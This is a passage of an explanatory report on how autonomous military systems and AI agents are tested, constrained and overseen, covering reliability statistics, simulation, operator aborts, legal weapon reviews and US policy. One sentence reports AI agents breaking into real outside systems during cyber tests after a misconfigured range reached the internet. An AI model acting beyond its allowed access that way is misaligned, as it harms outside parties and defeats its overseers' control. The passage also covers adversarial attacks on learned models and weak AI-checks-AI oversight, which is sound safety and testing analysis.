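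Because of these features, Davidovic argues that people who approve an agent's recommendations no longer exercise real judgment, since the agent has already determined what to look for and what the evidence means. She concludes that some agents, particularly those that merge battlefield data for lethal decisions, cannot be justified for the foreseeable future. Her argument is persuasive when the person sees only a summary, but weaker when the agent keeps links to the original pictures and reports and someone has time to open them. However, armies want these agents largely to save time.

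Language models' errors cluster too, so asking a second model to check the answer may not catch a mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models from different companies and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For human forecasters the usual figure is between 0.1 and 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. Better models may not solve this, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. None of these tests involved military software, and the forecasting study used models that are now old. The results still give a planner good reason to have a person compare the agent's answer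 with the original pictures, and not to count a second model's agreement as independent evidence.

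## What must testers be able to do?

Before a unit relies on the search aircraft, testers have to find out how often its detector goes wrong and in which conditions. Armed forces usually test a weapon twice. In *developmental testing*, the manufacturer and government engineers look for faults while the design can still change. In *operational testing*, a government team checks whether the weapon works in realistic conditions before full production begins. Testers reason in much the same way both times, starting well before the first flight.

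### Turning a mission into measurable questions

A tester cannot measure "attack armoured vehicles in this area and nothing else" until somebody has decided what counts as a trial and what counts as a failure. Suppose a trial is one 40-minute mission in attack mode, and a failure is any strike on something other than an armoured vehicle. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of other vehicles would fail almost every mission over an area with 1,000 of them. To pass 99 missions in 100, it could wrongly flag only about one other vehicle in 100,000, assuming independent errors. A manufacturer who counts vehicles and a commander who counts missions can therefore both say "99 per cent" and mean error rates that differ a thousandfold.

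Testers must count the armoured vehicles an aircraft misses as well as the tractors it strikes, because an aircraft that never attacked anything would strike no tractors. They also need separate measures of whether it stays inside the boundary, stops on time and aborts when ordered.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives an example in which engineers want a robot arm to pick up a tool without hitting anything around it. They write that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool, but these requirements conflict because the tool is an object. Listing the objects to avoid does not help much, because the list will leave out anything added to the bench later. If the engineers delete the no-contact requirement as untestable, the designer does not know what to build and the tester has nothing to measure.

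"Attack no civilian vehicles" has a similar weakness, because a farmer's tractor may be towing a field gun. The tester should notice that nobody has decided whether the aircraft may attack that tractor, and ask the constraint-setters. Raising such questions is easier if testers join while others are still writing the requirements, as the guidebook recommends.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the aircraft flies n missions without a failure. Let R be the reliability that the testers hope to show, meaning the chance that a single mission passes. If the missions are independent, an aircraft with reliability R passes all n of them with probability R multiplied by itself n times, or R^n. Testers want this probability to be small, because a clean record is then unlikely unless the aircraft is better than R. For a confidence level C, they need

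R^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since R is less than 1, ln(R) is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Testers need 299 missions without a failure to have 95 per cent confidence in 99 per cent reliability, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is about 298.1. For 99.9 per cent reliability, they need 2,995. The last column below shows how many missions they need if they repeat the test in 72 sets of conditions.

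| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Missions without failure | Flying time at 40 minutes each | Missions for 72 sets of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 19 hours | 2,088 |
| 95% | 59 | 39 hours | 4,248 |
| 99% | 299 | 199 hours | 21,528 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 1,997 hours | 215,640 |

Here, 95 per cent "confidence" means that an aircraft less than 99 per cent reliable would pass the 299-mission test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the aircraft is reliable enough.

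The test can also reject good machines. An aircraft with a true reliability of 99.9 per cent has a tenth of the permitted failure rate, yet it would fail at least once in 299 missions about a quarter of the time. Testers can allow for this by accepting one failure, but they then need 473 missions to make the same claim. They must choose which rule to use before they start. If engineers repair the detector after a failure, testers must start the count again, because all 299 missions must come from the same machine.

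Testers can conclude little from a short record. Ukraine's TFL-1 guidance module hit its target in each of its first ten test launches, which is encouraging but supports a claim of only 74 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence. Even 299 successes would be weak evidence if the aircraft flew every mission over one field with the same few vehicles parked in it, because those missions are not independent and the sample is closer to one trial than to 299.

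### Covering the conditions

The formula covers only one set of conditions. Suppose the aircraft may have to work over four kinds of terrain, in three kinds of weather and at three light levels, with or without decoys. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. Showing 99 per cent reliability in each would take 72 × 299 = 21,528 missions, or almost 600 days of continuous flying for one aircraft.

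Testers could instead spread 299 missions over all 72 combinations. If the mix matched what the aircraft would meet in use, 299 successes would support a claim of 99 per cent reliability on average. But each combination would get only about four missions, and four successes support a claim of just 47 per cent. Suppose the combinations were equally common, and the aircraft failed half its missions in one of them and none elsewhere. Its average reliability would still be more than 99 per cent, but a commander who always flew in that combination, say over snow at dusk with decoys about, would see about half the missions fail.

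Real conditions vary far more than this. The Department of Defense guidebook lists many, including sun angle, wind, ground surface, wildlife, bystanders and enemy action, and estimates that the combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Testers cannot try them all, so they must be able to choose a small number of trials and know what they have to assume to generalise from the results.

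### Ways to need fewer trials

*Experimental design* means choosing trials so that each one gives information about several conditions. In the example, 12 well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of conditions, such as snow with decoys or forest with low light. Testing each of the 12 to the same standard takes 3,588 missions instead of 21,528. This approach assumes that no important failure needs three conditions at once. If decoys fool the detector only in snow at dusk, the 12 combinations may miss the problem. Testers can also fit a statistical model that estimates the effect of each condition from all the missions together, but then they must assume that the model correctly describes how the conditions interact.

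Testers can simulate thousands of missions, including ones too dangerous to fly. The guidebook recommends running the aircraft's actual software inside the simulator, and having the government own the simulator so that it is independent of the developer. Testers then compare the simulator's predictions with live flights, and both the average and the spread of results have to match. For example, a simulator might correctly predict an average of two false flags per mission but show them coming one or two at a time, when in reality they come in bursts of 20. Testers who relied on it would underestimate the number of false flags in the worst mission.

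A simulator also contains only what somebody put into it. If its vehicle library has no tractor with a front loader, the aircraft will never attack one in simulation. A simulated failure is therefore more useful than a simulated success, since testers can check whether the failure happens in a real flight. The guidebook calls simulation a complement to live testing and warns against relying on it too much.

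Britain has tried combining simulated and live testing. In October 2023, ten small and medium-sized companies spent three days demonstrating a synthetic copy of Radnor Range in Wales for Dstl, the government's defence laboratory, according to the laboratory's *Project Zeus*. They could vary the weather, terrain and satellite navigation in the copy, and the results could then be checked in live trials. The laboratory's technical lead said such testing could speed delivery to the front line. The demonstration showed that the parts can work together, but not that the synthetic range predicts a robot's failures.

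Testers can also use *prior data*. If the manufacturer has already flown 200 clean missions and they count in full, the testers need to fly only 99 more. Counting them in full assumes the manufacturer flew the same software in comparable conditions and reported every mission, including the bad ones. Testers who doubt this might count each earlier mission as half a mission, which leaves 199 to fly. No formula gives the right discount, so testers should state the one they chose.

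The US Department of Defense's rules for operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), direct testers to use all relevant data, including the contractor's. They also require an independent set of test data that the developers never see. This set must share no examples with the development data and must include both familiar and unfamiliar cases, to show how well the model performs under distribution shift. Secrecy matters because developers who know the test pictures can adjust the detector, perhaps without meaning to, until it does well on them, and the score then no longer predicts how well it will do on new pictures.

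### Including the operator in the trial

In attack mode the operator can abort, so testers need to know how often a trained operator stops a bad strike in time. Ordinary missions provide little evidence of this. If the aircraft chooses a wrong target in one mission out of 100, testers get about three chances in 299 missions to see whether the operator stops the strike.

Testers therefore have to plant errors, for example by parking a tractor that they know will fool the detector. If operators catch all 29 of 29 planted errors, the formula supports a claim that they catch at least 90 per cent. But operators who expect planted errors are probably more alert than they would be late on a quiet night, so the errors should be rare and unannounced, which makes the trial long again.

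The kind of trial depends on the human's role. In report mode, testers mainly check whether the screen gives the operator what they need to choose a target well. In attack mode, the Department of Defense guidebook would have testers check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator responds effectively. If no operator can step in, testers focus on whether the machine stays within the commander's intent. The operational-test manual adds that testers should measure how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which people expect it to perform. They should also evaluate the users' instructions, because a clear warning late in a long document may be of little use to a tired operator.

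Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes a two-week simulator study in which the US Army Research Laboratory had 13 soldiers run a formation against a human-controlled opposing force. The formation included a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles and an aircraft. The soldiers coordinated well, and the workload they reported stayed stable as the missions became more complex. This is good evidence that a small group can manage several robots in those conditions. But people can feel comfortable while missing a machine's errors, and workload ratings don't measure how many errors they miss.

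### Looking for failures on purpose

Trials that imitate ordinary use reveal common failures, but testers have to search deliberately for rare ones. It is cheaper to start that search on paper.

One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid, then diagram who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, they ask how it could cause harm if it doesn't happen, happens when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, they work out what could lead to each case.

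The abort command on the search aircraft can go wrong in several ways. The operator may not send it because the picture looks convincing, or may send it when the aircraft's programmed route home crosses the infantry company's position. A slow link may deliver it after the weapon has left the aircraft. The aircraft may also obey only until its next detection and then resume the attack. Testers would find none of these problems if they only pressed the button on a clear day and watched the aircraft turn away.

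The guidebook reports that a team applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the required airworthiness and safety processes but had not yet begun its test flights. The analysts found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Among other things, the handover between human and machine was sometimes ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might not have been safe. However, the results depend heavily on who does the analysis, and the method doesn't estimate how likely each problem is.

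Software can then search for problems in simulation. One technique is to look for conditions where a small change causes a large change in behaviour, such as a sun angle at which the detection rate suddenly drops. Testers then try the real aircraft in those conditions. Another is to feed the system random or invalid inputs, or cut its network connection, to see whether it fails safely. The operational-test manual also requires testers to attack the learned components as a capable enemy would, by trying to deceive the model with altered inputs, corrupt its training data and extract information from it.

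Failures found in this way show what can go wrong but not how often it will. Testers should keep them out of the 299 missions, because a team that searches for weak spots will make the aircraft look worse than it would be in ordinary use. It is more dangerous to treat a search that finds nothing as evidence that the aircraft is reliable, because the team may only have lacked imagination.

Testers must also verify that the range is set up as intended. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic reported that its AI agents broke into real outside systems during cyber tests in 2026, after a misconfiguration had connected the supposed simulation to the internet. Before the search aircraft takes off, testers must check that its weapon is inert, the abort link works and no live command network is receiving the aircraft's reports.

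### Stating the operating envelope

When the trials end, testers have to say where the evidence supports relying on the aircraft. A usable statement might read: "Detector version 4 can be relied on over dry farmland and steppe, in daylight without rain or snow, from 300 to 800 metres up. In these conditions, at least 99 per cent of missions will have no false strike, at 95 per cent confidence. The detector is unreliable near inflatable decoys. It has not been tested in towns or among harvesting machinery." The last two sentences give different warnings, because the testers know the aircraft performs badly near decoys but don't know how it performs in towns. A commander might accept one risk and refuse the other.

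An aircraft just short of 99 per cent reliable in all 72 combinations would still pass three or four of them by luck, so an envelope drawn around every combination it passes in one round of trials may be too wide. Testers can guard against this by running a second round in the combinations it passed. They can also check whether those combinations make sense together. If the aircraft passes in fog but fails in sunshine over the same field, it probably passed in fog by luck.

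The Department of Defense manual calls for model cards, which are short documents describing a model's capabilities, limitations and measured performance. Operators and planners may never see them.

### Testing again after an update

The old guarantee no longer holds after an update, because the 299 missions tested version 4 of the detector, not version 5. If engineers retrained the detector every two weeks and testers repeated the full trial each time, the aircraft would have to fly 7,774 missions a year for one set of conditions.

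Testers can avoid much of this work if the software has separate parts. If the boundary rule has its own block of code and engineers change only the detector, most of the earlier evidence about the boundary still holds. To test the changed detector, testers can first rerun stored pictures and simulated missions, which takes hours. They then fly live trials in the conditions the update was meant to improve and in a random sample of other conditions. The random sample matters because a harmful update can leave scores on the old test pictures almost unchanged, as Eker and colleagues found with artificial infrared images.

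Directive 3000.09 requires testing after changes to check that critical safety features have not degraded. The Department of Defense also wants testers to look for new operating states, meaning conditions the system can be in, such as "searching without a link". Each new state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require operational testing of the whole weapon. Testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This seems wise, but full retesting takes time that delays the correction.

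Conditions can change even if the software does not, so the manual requires testers to help detect drift in the incoming data and to support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode. For the search aircraft, the safer mode would be report mode.

### Official guidance and the skills it expects

Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, explain that US Department of Defense instructions and manuals set out requirements, while guidebooks go into more detail. Guidance is generally optional, so the guidebook on autonomous systems recommends most of the methods above without requiring them. It does not claim that they guarantee success. A companion guidebook, the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers software with learned components.

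The operational-test manual is binding, but it concentrates on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, as they did for the search aircraft's detector. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The December 2024 version therefore has no procedures for the language-model agents that the Pentagon now wants for battle management. The Pentagon promised to update the manual once test procedures for generative AI and reinforcement learning had matured.

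In Britain, the Ministry of Defence has its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, which it published in November 2024.

No single person is likely to have all the skills that the American documents call for. Somebody has to know statistics and experimental design, and somebody has to understand how models learn and what is in their training data. The team also needs people who can measure human performance, run a range safely and recognise an unrealistic tactic. The guidebook describes the usual shortage, in which experienced testers have no training in autonomy, AI specialists have never tested a weapon, and many of the people who depend on the results know neither field. To address this, the manual requires experts in AI or autonomy on the test team.

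The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) set a lower and perhaps more realistic goal. According to its *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), its guidance was meant to take testers without AI expertise to roughly an "80-90% solution". That could help greatly with routine work, such as computing a detection rate correctly. The remaining 10 to 20 per cent probably includes deciding whether a simulator is good enough and whether 299 missions were really independent, and a checklist cannot settle either question. People who can answer such questions are hard to recruit, and officials in several services told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they struggle to compete with private-sector pay.

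### Does testing slow weapons down?

The GAO's audits give evidence for both sides of this argument. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) found that 79 major weapon programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years for a similar group in 2019. Programmes often blame delays on problems that come up in testing. The auditors see testing more as a "canary in the coal mine" that reveals a programme's original promises were unrealistic.

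The auditors' remedy is to test earlier and more often. They compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital copies of the product, and collecting feedback from users throughout. The policies for the two acquisition routes on which the department spends most largely lacked these practices. The auditors also reviewed eight programmes and found no evidence that any had put the practices into effect. Air Force test officials said that programmes had typically received findings only after the final report was signed, so known faults went uncorrected until then.

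The GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, the Navy was responsible for the rejection because it did not want to require agreements in its test plans on how to collect user feedback.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and the number later rose to 45, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's land warfare group fell from 19 posts to four and had five in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The remaining staff took on more programmes, some outside their expertise. They mentioned gaps in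 electronic warfare, which is worrying for robots that have to work through jamming.

The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Not all of this was due to the cuts, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. A more telling figure is that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track Pentagon route that skips some of the usual steps so that new weapons arrive sooner. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to watch more of these efforts. Staff told the GAO that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law requires on other routes.

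Hegseth argued for speed in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A weapon protects nobody during 12 years of development, and the enemy may have changed its jammers twice before it arrives. His memo on the test office also projected savings of $300 million a year. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter to Hegseth calling the cuts reckless and objecting that the department had provided no analysis to justify them.

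The GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but no confirmed case of it. How serious this risk is depends on the kind of failure. If a drone often misses its target, soldiers will notice within days, and fielding it early may well be the fastest way to improve it. But if it attacks a tractor once in 500 missions, each unit may see nothing wrong for months. Independent testing is most valuable for such rare failures, so the savings from cutting it look least attractive there.

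### When units do the testing

The Pentagon's newest plan for robots moves much of the judging to the units that use them, so operators would do testers' work as part of their own. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, which is to lead to a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to MeriTalk, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter on 19 October that competitions, exercises and performance in combat would determine which systems the department buys in quantity and which it drops. They promised that no system would be "declared ready on paper". The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* quotes them calling operational units "incubators".

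This plan has several advantages. Soldiers find faults that engineers overlook, and an enemy's real jammers are a better test than imitations. Units at war also fly far more missions than any test range could host. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions in three months, and a careful record of that many flights would let testers answer questions that they cannot answer from 299 missions. The plan also provides the user feedback that the GAO found missing.

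But combat is a poorly designed experiment. Units send a robot where they expect it to work, so its record looks better than it would elsewhere. They also change tactics and software as they go, so if three units each fly 100 missions with different versions, the results can't be treated as 300 trials of the same system. The worst problem is that many errors go unnoticed. A crew may see a tank burn but never learn that another target they destroyed was a tractor, because nobody visited the wreck. If units are funded according to how many hits they record, they have little reason to check what they hit.

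These faults can be partly fixed. A unit could log every mission, including uneventful ones, with the software version, the conditions, the flags, the aborts and the result. Someone outside the unit could check a random sample of the video. Exercises could include planted tractors. None of this needs a large staff, but someone with a tester's training has to design it before the first mission, because nobody can reconstruct missing records later.

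The Agincourt letter lists both exercises and combat as sources of evidence, but Directive 3000.09 treats them differently. It requires senior approval before most autonomous weapons are fielded, and defines fielding as operational use, as distinct from tests, exercises and experiments. A unit could therefore try the search aircraft's attack mode in a competition or an exercise before that approval, but could not use it in combat without approval or a waiver, even if everyone involved called the mission a trial.

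It is not yet clear who will check the units' conclusions. The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that a joint task force will probably handle operational testing, training and deployment, and that a Senate bill would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests. Either arrangement would probably be quick, but the organisation responsible for getting robots into use would also decide whether they are ready, and the independent office now has fewer people to question that decision.

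## What must the people who set the constraints know?

Test results protect people only if the constraint-setters turn them into limits on what the robot may do. Setting those limits is part of the attack itself. Joshua Hughes, a legal scholar, notes that Britain's manual on the law of armed conflict places the duty to take precautions on everyone with discretion over an attack. He also cites the military lawyer William Boothby, who, for autonomous attacks, would extend the duty to the people who evaluate intelligence, choose the search area and targets, and enter them into the system.

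### Seven kinds of constraint

A limit can be part of the machine's hardware, part of its software, or a procedure that people follow. The table shows how this might work for the search aircraft.

| Constraint | Example | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Armoured vehicles only | Software (the learned detector) | A tractor scores above the threshold |
| Area | Inside given coordinates | Software, with fuel as an outer limit | Jamming causes an error in the aircraft's position |
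| Duration | 40 minutes | Software timer, with fuel as an outer limit | Someone enters the wrong start time |
| Number of engagements | Two strikes | Hardware, if it carries two weapons | The ground crew loads four |
| Surroundings | No farm work or civilian traffic | Procedure (intelligence, timing, road closures) | A farmer starts early |
| Required approval | Operator approves each strike | Software lock, procedure or both | The operator approves without looking |
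| Abort conditions | Turn back if the link drops or the operator says so | Software and procedure | The order arrives after the weapon's release |

Hardware limits are crude but dependable. An aircraft with two weapons cannot make a third strike, whatever its detector does, and one with an hour's fuel can overstay a 40-minute mission by at most 20 minutes. Software can set much finer limits, but they are only as reliable as the code or training behind them. Procedures can account for things the aircraft's sensors don't pick up, such as a village wedding, but they work only if people follow them under pressure.

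Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sort such measures into controls on the weapon, on its environment, and on how people interact with it while it operates. At a workshop held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, experts tried combinations of these controls on fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air, and found that no single combination suited every mission. An enemy can also remove the operator's control partway through a mission by jamming the communications link, so planners have to ask whether the other limits would be enough on their own.

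It is often hard to tell from outside whether a limit is built into a weapon or set by procedure. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, according to Tan, and the company has marketed them as supervised by an operator who can step in. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still decide whether to attack each target. Tan attributes this requirement to both the system's design and standard operating procedure. To the extent that it is procedural, a commander could drop it with one order, and the drone could then attack without approval for each target, with no change to its code. Anyone who relies on a human approving every strike should therefore ask whether the drone's design prevents it from attacking without approval, or whether only its operators' instructions do.

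Approval is also the limit that a force in a hurry is most likely to drop. NDTV reported that the revised American targeting doctrine says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

### From a legal rule to a number

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects. The main treaty text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under its rules, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and attackers may not target fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. If attackers are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must assume that the person is. They must also do everything feasible to verify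 that a target is a military objective.

A commander might turn this into a rule of engagement: "You may attack enemy armoured vehicles in area K from 06:00 to 06:40. Do not attack vehicles that are surrendering or carrying wounded. If in doubt, do not attack." The order differs from the law because it refers to vehicles, while the law also concerns the people inside. This usually makes little difference, since the crew of an enemy tank are nearly always fighters. It matters when the vehicle is an armoured ambulance, which is why the commander added an exception.

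The planner and the engineer then have to express the order in terms that the aircraft can check:

- Object class: armoured vehicle
- Detector score: at least 0.9
- Position: inside area K
- Time: 06:00 to 06:40

The constraints still include the area and the time, but they no longer include "enemy", because the people who labelled the training pictures marked the type of vehicle and not the army that owned it. A captured tank or an ally's tank gets the same label as an enemy's. "Surrendering" and "carrying wounded" are also lost, because a white flag held out of a hatch changes only a few pixels and nobody trained the detector to find it.

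The most misleading change replaces "if in doubt" with a confidence threshold of 0.9. Legal doubt depends on everything the attackers know or could feasibly find out, including a patrol's report that farmers are moving machinery this morning, but the score reflects only the picture. It can be high even for an object the detector has never encountered. The threshold also has no legal source. Hughes found nothing in the protocol's commentary or in case law that specifies how much confidence the rule against indiscriminate attacks requires. An engineer who chooses 0.9 because it worked best on the test pictures has made a legal judgment, probably without realising it.

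Even the shortened rule may not survive inside the detector, which can mistake a tractor's front loader for a gun barrel.

People who set constraints can make up for some of what a target profile leaves out if they list the omissions and cover each one with another limit. If the profile can't tell enemy armour from other armour, they can choose an area with no friendly or neutral armour. A no-strike list can cover a field hospital and the road that ambulances use to reach it. Surrender is harder to cover, and may need a person who watches the video and has time to act. Boulanin and colleagues similarly conclude that a technical target profile is not an effective safeguard on its own, because the legal protection of a person or object can change very quickly with the person's behaviour or the object's use. They think weapons aimed at people are likely to need human control during the attack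 in all circumstances.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose to automate part of the translation. Lawyers and commanders would write the rules of engagement and the mission plan as clauses that a computer can evaluate, and load them into the machine before launch. A separate component would check each intended action against the clauses, then allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named commander. The machine's authority to act would expire at the limits of area, time and target class, even if it had lost its communications link. This could prevent limits from being lost between the headquarters and the aircraft, and would leave a record of who had authorised what. But a clause that permits attacks on armoured vehicles would also permit an attack on a tractor if the detector had labelled it as an armoured vehicle. The paper lists practical testing of the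 idea among its open questions.

### What a weapon review needs from the tests

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Because a weapon may be unlawful in only some circumstances, a reviewer can approve it with conditions. For the search aircraft, a reviewer might require units to use attack mode only inside the operating envelope and never where farm machinery is working.

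The reviewer can write such a condition only if the test report supports it. A reviewer can base a condition on the finding that a detector wrongly flagged 20 per cent of tractors and almost no cars, but not on an overall accuracy of 99 per cent. Reviewers therefore need error rates for each kind of object and setting, the number of trials behind them, and a list of what nobody tested. The report must also identify the exact software version and show how well the area limit, the timer and the abort command worked, because the legal case for the weapon may depend on these controls.

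Developers' records should contain much of this. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, recommend that developers keep an entry for each autonomous capability in a weapon, such as navigation or target recognition. The entry would cover the capability's intended uses and known risks, how it interacts with other capabilities, what people must learn before they use it, and where units may deploy it. Interactions should be recorded because two functions that are harmless on their own can be risky together. For example, better navigation lets the search aircraft fly further, which may take it over terrain where its detector is unreliable.

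Their worked example is a system that recognises people by their faces, postures or movements. They suggest that its testers ask questions a lawyer would want answered. Can it tell that a person is wounded, surrendering or otherwise out of action? Can it assess the person's surroundings? Does it still work if people change their appearance or behaviour to mislead it? If the testers find that it cannot recognise surrender, the reviewer does not necessarily have to reject the system, but must require some other safeguard or limit its use to situations where surrender does not arise.

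Blycha and colleagues argue that retraining a system, or letting it learn in the field, should reopen its legal review, because the system in use is no longer the one that was reviewed. But the Pentagon is under pressure to move quickly. It has ordered lawyers to finish reviews of weapons that shoot down drones generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

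Sharing earlier work in this way is sensible for a gun that has not changed, but with a learned detector, somebody has to decide whether two weeks of retraining is a material change. The version number will not show this. Since a harmful update can pass the old tests, it seems safer to treat retraining as material until testers have shown otherwise. Ten days may be enough to read good test evidence but not to produce it. The ten days start only when the necessary information arrives, so reviewers may have the most influence by knowing what information to ask for.

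### Choosing the area

A planner who cannot improve the detector can still raise the share of its flags that are correct by choosing where to use it. In the original search area, with 10 armoured vehicles and 1,000 others, only about 49 per cent of flags were correct. Suppose the planner finds a smaller area with the same 10 armoured vehicles and only 50 others. If the detector still flags 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and 1 per cent of the rest, it produces on average 9.5 correct flags and 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 false ones. The share of correct flags rises to 9.5 / (9.5 + 0.5), or 95 per cent.

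The aircraft is unchanged, and the improvement comes entirely from the planner's knowledge of what is on the ground. People who set constraints must therefore be skilled at judging the environment as well as the machine, including whether the error rates will be the same in the new place.

A false-flag rate of 1 per cent, averaged over 1,000 vehicles, may not hold in a smaller area. The detector could have reached that average by wrongly flagging 10 of 50 tractors and none of 950 cars. If the smaller area is a group of farms, the 50 vehicles it could wrongly flag there may be those same tractors. It will then produce all 10 false flags again, and the planner's choice of a smaller area will not have reduced them.

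| Search area | Armoured vehicles | Other vehicles | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are right | Missions with a false flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 49% | Almost all |
| Smaller, ordinary traffic | 10 | 50 | 1% | 95% | 40% |
| Smaller, all tractors | 10 | 50 | 20% | 49% | Almost all |
| Smaller, most tanks gone | 1 | 50 | 1% | 66% | 40% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. Even at 95 per cent, roughly four missions in ten would include a false flag, because the chance that the detector flags none of 50 other vehicles is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent. In report mode that is a good result, because the operator has only an occasional mistake to reject. In attack mode, the aircraft might strike a civilian vehicle on four missions in ten. To reduce this to one mission in 100 with the same detector, the planner would need an area with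 only one civilian vehicle.

Limits on weapons and mission time can also help. If the aircraft carries two weapons, it can make at most two wrong strikes, even if the planner has misjudged everything else. A shorter mission gives fewer vehicles time to drive into the area. It also leaves less time for the planner's information to go out of date, which matters because every flag will be false if the tanks leave before the aircraft arrives.

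Meeting one limit can also mean breaking another. In a paper on human control of autonomous systems, Wood (2026) describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Wood suggests keeping it away from farmland, or using it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks still are. That is good advice for this weapon because it relies on radar, sound and ground vibrations. The search aircraft, however, uses a camera, and its testers cleared it only for daylight. If its planner moved the mission to the night to avoid tractors, the surroundings would be safer, but the detector would be outside its operating envelope.

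### When the tank formation disperses

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous under American policy can depend on what an operator has selected as a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. In a case Tan describes, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

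The policy allows semi-autonomous weapons to find and track selected targets, so one could argue that the drones may search for these tanks, which are still the ones the operator selected even though they have moved apart. But unless something has followed each tank continuously since the operator's decision, the drones cannot tell whether a given tank was one of them. They have only a vehicle type and an area to go on, and the policy does not accept a type as a selected group. Tan thinks that the search would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear whether or how the commander would be responsible if the drones then broke the law.

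The second reading seems stronger, and arithmetic supports it. If the flight takes 10 minutes, the sighting is half an hour old on arrival. By then, tanks moving at 20 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where they were seen, an area of about 314 square kilometres. With one civilian vehicle per square kilometre and the search aircraft's error rates, about 75 per cent of the flags would be correct if all 10 tanks were still in that area. If the brigade could cut the sighting's age on arrival to 15 minutes, the radius would halve, the area would shrink to 79 square kilometres, and 92 per cent of the flags would be correct. The operator approved an attack on one cluster of tanks at a known place, but the drones would be searching hundreds of square kilometres, with risks that nobody had weighed.

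Tan wants the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bounded a target group must be. Until it does, planners can set the bounds for each mission before launch. They could define "this formation" in terms the drones can check, such as at least six armoured vehicles within 500 metres of one another and no more than two kilometres from the last sighting. If the drones find no such cluster, they request new instructions or turn back. But an enemy who learns the rule can escape by scattering. A brigade that finds this unacceptable can ask for approval to use the swarm as an autonomous weapon, which would at least make somebody consider the wider search openly. Commanders should expect tanks under threat to scatter, so one who gave no instructions for it could hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

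### Can limits set in advance replace supervision?

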